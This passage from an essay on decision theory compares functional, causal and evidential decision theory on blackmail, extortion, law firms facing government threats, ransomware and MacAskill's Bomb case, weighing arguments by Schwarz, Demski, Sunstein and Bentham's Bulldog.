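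Yudkowsky and Soares argue that self-knowledge, which some defenders of EDT rely on in the smoking case, doesn't help here. A woman who knows she will pay still has the same reason to pay. Making the predictor fallible doesn't remove that reason either. If he is 99% accurate and 1% of houses have termites, a refuser who gets the letter has a 50% chance of having termites. Her expected loss under EDT is then $500,000 if she refuses and about $1,100 if she pays.

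### Threateners who commit first

A policy of refusing threats works only if the threatener responds to it. On the island, the bomb's owner could have kept his slave by announcing beforehand that he would ignore any change in the slave's disposition, and Parfit remarks that the owner was foolish not to do so.

*Extortion* of this kind has no obvious solution even if each side can read the other's mind perfectly. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, the threatener might foresee that the victim would refuse, and leave her alone. But it is just as plausible that the threatener visibly commits to punishing a refusal, and the victim foresees this and gives in. If both commit without waiting to see what the other does, the threatener carries out the threat and both lose.

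Being the better predictor may even be a disadvantage. Suppose a machine can predict a man perfectly, but he can't see how the machine works. He can commit to refusing its threats, and the machine will predict this. The machine gains nothing by committing to punish him, because he can't check that it has.

Other threateners may not predict at all. Suppose a share q of threateners threaten everybody and punish every refusal, while the rest predict perfectly. With the earlier amounts, a payer loses $1,000 whichever kind she meets. A refuser loses nothing to the predictors and $100,000 to the others, so her average loss is q × $100,000. Refusing is the better policy only if q is below 1%.

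She could do better by refusing threateners who predict her response and paying those who don't, if she could tell them apart. But threateners would then have a reason to stop predicting, or to appear to have stopped. A man who stopped because he foresaw that she would pay people who don't predict is still responding to her policy, so she would want to refuse him too. She should pay only a man who would have threatened her whatever her policy was, but she may be unable to tell these two men apart.

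She also has to decide what counts as a threat. If she refuses threats but accepts offers, the extortionist can stop demanding $10 and start selling windshield protection for $10. The line between threats and offers depends on the baseline. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes, for example, that a law punishing people who fail to help in an emergency is technically extortion if their default would have been to walk past.

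Ignoring a broader range of threats has its own drawback. The neighbour who threatens to let the lane decay makes a threat by both Parfit's and Gauthier's definitions, but she does so to stop someone from shirking. If he is known to ignore threats, she won't bother to make one, and she will end up maintaining the lane for both of them. The disposition to ignore threats, which frees Parfit's slave, would therefore also let people take advantage of their neighbours.

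### Judging acts and judging rules

Refusing a threat may also protect others, because threats become less profitable as fewer people give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares measures against extortion to a public good, which everyone wants but would prefer someone else to provide.

In *Act Utilitarianism, Rule Utilitarianism, Rebellion, Resistance*, Sunstein (2026) applies this problem to the Trump administration's efforts in 2025 to punish law firms, universities and others. An act utilitarian does whatever will have the best consequences on this occasion, while a rule utilitarian follows the rules that would have the best consequences if nearly everyone accepted them. Sunstein thinks the events of 2025 put act utilitarianism "on trial", because people who weigh the likely consequences of each act may together produce bad outcomes. A rule against giving in might solve this collective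 action problem, but he warns that it may achieve nothing.

The earlier article *Is Resistance Futile?* (Sunstein, 2025) describes how a law firm might decide whether to resist. If it fights, it may make a powerful enemy who will find other ways to hurt it, even if it has an 80% chance of winning in court. If it gives in, it may face further demands. Sunstein compares the firms to German physicists under Hitler, who mostly kept quiet because they saw open protest as suicidal. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled that Germans kept asking what good their opposition would do, which he said had convinced him by 1931 that Hitler would come to power.

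Sunstein sometimes treats a self-interested firm as an act utilitarian, but the two can choose differently. An act utilitarian counts the benefits to everyone else, so she would accept some harm to her own firm if refusing did enough to protect the others. The physicists' case is harder because one person's refusal seems to make no difference. Suppose the government threatens twenty firms and will back down only if at least ten refuse. A firm that expects three others to refuse would be punished without changing the outcome if it joined them, so even an act utilitarian gives in. If all twenty reason this way, they all give in. A rule of refusing would save them if at least ten followed it, but if only nine did, those nine would be punished and nobody would be safer.

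FDT helps here only if the firms decide in nearly the same way, so that each can treat its own refusal as settling the others' too. In 2025 some firms gave in and others went to court. By that August, judges had ruled for the firms in all four of their challenges (The Nation, 2025). Papandrea (2026) lists the failure of the press, universities and law firms to act together among their main weaknesses. Fox (2025), in *Collective Action and the Lawyers Take Antitrust Off the Table*, argues that the leading firms should have resisted together at once. But firms that agreed on a joint response would have risked breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

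## Whether to refuse once the threat has come

Even a blackmailer who is almost never wrong about whether his victims will give in will sometimes threaten someone whose policy is to refuse. The policy was meant to prevent threats, and the victim must now decide whether to follow it even though it failed to prevent this one.

### A dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay in the blackmail case he describes in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, so even a follower of FDT could receive the demand. The victim is also rationally certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anybody.

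The argument for paying has four premises:

1. If he pays, he loses $1, and if he refuses, he faces ruin.
2. Nothing he does now will affect any later threat.
3. The threat has already come, and he can't choose for it not to have come.
4. A rational person compares only the outcomes that he can still bring about.

It follows that he should pay. The second premise rules out any benefit to his reputation from refusing. Schwarz stresses the third: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

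A follower of FDT rejects the fourth premise, because she also counts the threats that a policy of refusing prevents. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the blackmailer threatens every payer, FDT recommends refusing as long as he threatens fewer than one refuser in a million.

Schwarz says the advice to refuse is insane, but admits this isn't much of an objection. Yudkowsky and Soares think paying is irrational, and neither side can prove its view from premises the other accepts.

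Schwarz also questions whether followers of FDT do better. Among people who have received the demand, followers of CDT lose $1 and followers of FDT lose everything. Followers of FDT do better only if we also count the threats they never receive. He thinks it reasonable to count these, provided the agent's own dispositions prevented them. But we are then asking which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to give it the most utility over its lifetime, and the answer depends on the agent's surroundings. If someone will offer followers of FDT only bad options, the engineer should choose a different rule.

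FDT also takes into account things that the agent's own dispositions don't cause. In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends that he have them. But he already exists whatever he decides, and a son with the same father who followed CDT could remain childless and avoid the misery.

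### Pride in place of a new theory

Schwarz accepts that blackmailers leave refusers alone and that this is worth explaining, since similar situations must have come up often in human evolution. But he would explain it by what people want rather than how they decide. If a man has a strong sense of pride and would rather ruin both himself and his blackmailer than submit, refusing has the highest expected utility under ordinary CDT. Blackmailers who know this have no reason to approach him.

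The same method works for two identical prisoners. Each serves one year if both keep quiet and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. A selfish prisoner who follows CDT confesses. But suppose a prisoner cares as much about her twin's sentence as about her own. If the twin keeps quiet, they serve two years in total if she also keeps quiet and ten if she confesses. If the twin confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is never worse for her, so she can choose it while still following CDT.

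Pride has to be very strong to make the man refuse in the $1 case. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, he refuses only if the humiliation of submitting is as bad for him as losing another $999,999. A man this proud would also refuse a thug who threatens everyone without predicting anything, whereas a follower of FDT would pay. Pride gives nobody a reason to leave $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem, so Schwarz's ideal agent would still take both boxes. This doesn't worry Schwarz, because such situations practically never arise.

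When a threat arrives by mistake, the proud man refuses and faces the same ruin as a follower of FDT. He prefers that outcome to giving in, whereas a follower of FDT who has no pride likes it less.

### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill presents a case with no threatener. A woman must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left holds a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, whose error rate is one in a trillion trillion, simulated her to see which box she would take. It put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. In a note, the predictor explained that it had predicted Right and that the bomb is therefore in Left. The woman is happy, is the last person in the universe, and will never meet another agent or face another prediction.

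| | Predictor expected Left | Predictor expected Right |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | lives, pays nothing | burns to death |
| Take Right | lives, pays $100 | lives, pays $100 |

She can't decline both boxes. Taking Right is like paying the blackmailer, and taking Left is like refusing.

The note tells her that she is in the second column, so CDT and EDT both recommend Right. FDT recommends Left because, if her decision procedure produced "Left" in response to the bomb and the note, the simulation would have done the same, the predictor would have put no bomb in the box, and she would have saved $100.

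MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It requires an agent who is certain which state she is in and what each act would give her to choose the act with the most utility. Expected utility is a way of handling uncertainty, and here she has none. One might object that nobody should be completely certain about a bomb, but MacAskill replies that people can be certain of what is part of their evidence, and that a principle about near-certainty would work just as well.

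Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out more moderate advice. A woman who can see $1,000,000 in one transparent box and $1,000 in the other knows what each choice would give her, so the principle requires her to take both. For the same reason, it requires Schwarz's victim to pay his $1. The principle is therefore incompatible with FDT's treatment of threats, and anyone attracted to that treatment has a reason to doubt it. Bomb makes that doubt uncomfortable, because there FDT recommends a choice that the agent knows will be fatal.

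### How bad the fire would have to be

FDT doesn't recommend Left at any price. Let e be the predictor's error rate and H the harm of burning to death, measured in dollars. A woman whose policy is to take Left when she sees a bomb has an expected loss of e × H. If her policy is to take Right, she loses $100. Right is therefore the better policy when

H > $100 / e

| Predictor's error rate | Harm above which FDT recommends Right |
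|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in a billion | $100 billion |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | $100 trillion trillion |

Suppose she would give up $10 million to avoid this death. If the predictor errs once in 10,000, a follower of FDT pays the $100. With MacAskill's predictor, her expected loss from a policy of taking Left is a tiny fraction of a cent. FDT would still recommend Right if she thought no amount of money was worth any risk of burning to death, but people who drive across town to save $100 accept a much larger risk of a horrible death.

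FDT's recommendation also depends on how much she trusts the set-up. She may suspect that whoever left the note plants bombs regardless of what anyone would do. If her initial credence in this was more than 1 in 100,000, a policy of taking Left has an expected loss of more than $100, and FDT recommends Right. It would be hard for anyone to get evidence strong enough to push that credence lower, so a real follower of FDT who saw a bomb would almost certainly pay the $100. This makes the theory less dangerous in practice, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's question of what she should do if the story is true.

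### Judging by the odds beforehand

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts that FDT recommends Left and argues that this is correct. People disposed to take Left almost never see a bomb, and they save $100 in every other case. The essay quotes a comparison with passengers on a plane that crashed. Calling them fools for boarding would be unfair, because they had to decide before they knew it would crash. The decision theorist Abram Demski similarly writes, in his comments on MacAskill's essay, that to a supporter of FDT the objection is like a gambler's complaint that a bet at excellent odds was irrational because it lost.

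It matters to the critics that the woman can still take Right, whereas a gambler can't withdraw a bet after the dice have landed and a passenger can't leave a plane in mid-air. She is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that her plane is going to crash. That passenger would be foolish to board, even though flying is very safe.

Demski answers that a decision problem includes how the agent came to face it. He judges a policy by its expected utility under the probabilities the agent had before observing anything. MacAskill objects that this standard would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose someone initially expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. By his initial probabilities, avocado was the better choice, but he should now have hummus. Demski replies that a policy can depend on what the agent learns. Even by the initial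 probabilities, "eat whichever you turn out to like" is better than "eat avocado whatever happens". The best policy is therefore usually to respond to the evidence in the ordinary way. It recommends something else only in cases like Bomb, where the agent's response to one piece of evidence affects her prospects in situations where she never receives it.

Oddly, this standard can make the right choice depend on a problem's history. Imagine two women who each see a live bomb in the left-hand box and can pay $100 to take the right-hand box instead. MacAskill's predictor put the first bomb there, and the second remains from a war. Both women know exactly what each box would do to them, and they want the same things. On Demski's view, the first should take Left and the second should take Right. He accepts this, and says that FDT treats problems with different histories as radically different even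 when CDT and EDT treat them as the same.

### Whether she might be the simulation

Another defence of taking Left is that the woman can't be sure she is real. This defence depends on what the simulation sees, as another comment on MacAskill's essay points out. Suppose the simulated woman sees an empty left-hand box. She takes it because it is free, and the predictor leaves the real box empty unless it makes a mistake. If the real woman sees a bomb, she therefore knows the predictor has made a mistake. She can take Right without changing what her simulation did, so FDT recommends Right as well. FDT recommends Left only if the simulation also saw a bomb and a note.

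In that version, the woman can't tell from what she sees whether she is the simulation. If she is, taking Left hurts nobody and causes the predictor to leave the real box empty. Even a follower of CDT should take this possibility into account, as in Neal's treatment of Newcomb's problem.

The defence depends on how likely she is to be the simulation. Suppose she cares only about what happens to the real woman, and values avoiding the fire at $10 million. Taking Left gains $100 if she is simulated and loses $9,999,900 if she is real, so Left is better only if the probability that she is real is below 1 in 100,000. If she expects to take Right, she should put this probability at about a half, because the real woman sees a bomb whenever the simulation takes Right. CDT then recommends Right. But if she is sure she will take Left, the real woman almost never sees a bomb, so a woman who sees one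 is almost certainly the simulation, and CDT recommends Left. Under CDT, the defence therefore supports whichever choice she already expects to make, and gives her no reason to change her mind if she was going to pay.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a philosophy blogger, rejects the defence in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, arguing that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious and that the woman knows she is conscious. This stipulation may not be possible, because a functionalist about the mind would say that a simulation this accurate must be conscious. And if the woman can use her consciousness to tell that she is real, this may affect her choice, and a simulation without consciousness may no longer predict it well.

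His other objection is stronger. Decision theorists usually assume that the agent is self-interested in these cases. A selfish simulation doesn't care whether some other woman saves $100, so taking Left gains her nothing if she is simulated and burns her to death if she is real. She should therefore take Right. The comment about what the simulation sees grants this point for selfish people. It says that updateless decision theory (a close relative of FDT that evaluates policies without updating on observations) in effect requires an agent to care about her copies. Another reader replied that a selfish person would still want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The selfish person could answer, as Schwarz's victim does when he pays, that she didn't bind herself and that the binding would be no use to her now.

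### The exchange of 2026

The essay Bentham's Bulldog published in June 2026 restarted the argument. He adds a case to which the defence from rarity doesn't apply. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor who is 99.9% accurate wakes only the people it expects to painfully cut off a leg thirty years after waking. Under FDT, a man who has been awake for thirty years should cut off his leg, because people disposed to do this are much more likely to be woken. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is crazy, since the man is already awake.

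Followers of FDT rarely see the bomb in Bomb, but nearly all of them wake up in this case and then lose a leg, so a defender can't dismiss the bad outcome as a freak event. She has to say that thirty years of waking life are worth a leg, and that the man should give up his leg for what he has already received. Gauthier's farmer also helps a neighbour who has already helped him, but unlike the sleeper, he had made somebody a promise.

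The essay also argues that FDT has no definite content. To apply it, an agent must know how other algorithms would differ if hers had produced a different output. The obvious approach is to treat her own output as evidence about them, but then the woman in the smoking lesion case would have to abstain, as on the plain version of EDT. Considering only evidence about other algorithms doesn't help. Bentham's Bulldog imagines an algorithm that checks people for the lesion and, if it finds one, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. The woman's output would be evidence of what this algorithm had done, so she would again have to abstain. The practical version of FDT avoids this by requiring a usable match between her decision-making and the other process, but it also settles fewer cases. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that any academic decision theorist accepts FDT, and reports that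 even Levinstein, who defended it in print with Soares, does not.

#### Bomb as ransomware

Defenders of FDT can make Bomb look less bizarre by comparing it to ransomware. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to release it. If the company refuses, it loses the data, and the criminal has wasted effort and attracted police attention. He therefore attacks if he predicts that the company will pay, and otherwise leaves it alone.

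| Bomb | Ransomware |
|---|---|
| The predictor expects Right and plants the bomb | The criminal expects payment and encrypts the data |
| The predictor expects Left and leaves the box empty | The criminal expects a refusal and doesn't attack |
| Take Right for $100 | Pay the $100 ransom |
| Take Left and burn | Refuse and lose the data |

The comparison changes MacAskill's story only by making the criminal lose something when the company refuses, which gives him a reason to behave as the predictor does. On this view, a company that refuses and loses its data has not necessarily made a mistake, because its policy protects it almost all the time and only rarely leads to a loss. In games against other people, players often accept a loss in one situation because being prepared to accept it helps them in others.

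The many people who think companies should refuse to pay ransoms may be thinking of the next attack or of other companies. MacAskill excluded both considerations by making the woman the last person in the universe. If we exclude them here too, the company is in the same position as Schwarz's victim. Criminals also make far more mistakes than the predictor in Bomb. If losing the data costs $10 million and criminals attack even one refusing company in a thousand, refusers lose $10,000 on average, and FDT itself recommends paying the $100. So the comparison explains why someone might adopt a policy of refusing, but people who think the woman should take Right can accept that explanation without changing their minds.

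#### A theory of commitment

Another response gives up the claim that taking Left is rational. *Decision theory and metaphysics* introduces a series of essays that derives FDT's practical advice from "commitment theory". Everyone agrees that a person should bind herself to refuse blackmail if she can do so before anyone has predicted her response. Instead of committing separately for each possible threat, she could make one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to. CDT or EDT could still determine which acts are rational, while commitment theory would study when people should bind themselves to act irrationally later.

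A woman who has made this commitment takes Left out of loyalty to her earlier self, and can agree with Schwarz that doing so is insane. This resolves much of the disagreement, since Schwarz objected mainly to the claim that such choices are rational.

It is less clear that people can make such a commitment. Resolving to get up early makes a person somewhat more likely to do it, but the same may not be true of resolving to burn to death. If the woman would lose her nerve, an accurate simulation would have shown this, and the predictor would have planted the bomb.

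The timing of the commitment is also a problem, because the predictor in MacAskill's Bomb case is long dead. If the woman made her commitment after the predictor ran the simulation, it had no effect on what is in the box, and a follower of CDT had no reason to let it cover this case. FDT recommends Left no matter when she adopted the theory. Her commitment and FDT therefore agree about Bomb only if she committed herself before the predictor examined her, or if she chooses her commitments for what they are evidence of instead of what they cause.

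The series treats commitment theory only as a starting point. According to its introduction, the full view makes sense only given certain metaphysical views, which later essays defend. A supporter of FDT may also think commitment theory gives up too much, because she wanted a theory on which people should simply do what is rational and never need to bind themselves to do anything else.

### Act, disposition and design

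The two sides agree about most of the facts, including that accurate predictors threaten refusers less often, that a person would do well to become a refuser before the prediction, and that a refuser who is threatened anyway would be better off paying. They disagree about whether "rational" applies to the act, the disposition behind it or the design of the agent. This question is the first of the four disagreements discussed in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, part of an earlier debate between Bentham's Bulldog and Heighn, a defender of FDT.

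MacAskill suggests assessing acts, dispositions, sets of rules and so on separately. On what he calls global CDT, the right one of each kind is the one with the best expected effects. A chess player wins by giving checkmate, but she plays better if she follows maxims such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, it may be right to be the kind of person who refuses blackmailers, although each refusal is the wrong act. MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which decision procedure is best to have, so he finds it odd that they present FDT as a rival to theories that assess acts.

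People who apply "rational" to acts must accept that someone known to follow their advice will receive more threats, and may have good reason to make herself irrational if she can. Demski points out that CDT and EDT would both recommend adopting FDT for many future problems, while FDT recommends keeping itself. MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog see no contradiction here, because the best disposition to have needn't produce rational acts. But this means they can't defend their theory by claiming that its followers do best over a lifetime.

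People who apply it to dispositions must reject Guaranteed Payoffs. They have to say that the woman should choose a painful death over losing $100, even when she knows her choice will benefit nobody. They can reply that such cases are extremely rare, but that doesn't make her outcome any better, and in the case of the sleepers it isn't true. They must also accept that what a person should do can depend on possibilities she knows did not happen.

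An engineer deciding how to build an agent has to know what world it will face, even if she doesn't judge which choices are rational. MacAskill notes that if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope his daughter followed some other theory. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair and claim only that FDT does best when the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. Bentham's Bulldog replies with a predictor who gives a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He thinks this is no more unfair than Newcomb's problem, which also rewards people for being disposed to choose in a certain way. A defender of FDT can answer that this predictor rewards behaviour in a different problem from the one the agent faces. Even so, an engineer who expected her agent to meet that predictor would build it to take both boxes.

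Some philosophers try to show that if a disposition is rational, acting on it is rational too. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan against her present preferences. Some, like Gauthier's, appeal to the value of a way of deliberating that allows such choices. Others hold that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. This might excuse a man who long ago decided never to pay blackmailers and refuses the $1 demand without reconsidering. It is harder to apply to Bomb, because a woman looking at a live bomb has a very good reason to reconsider.
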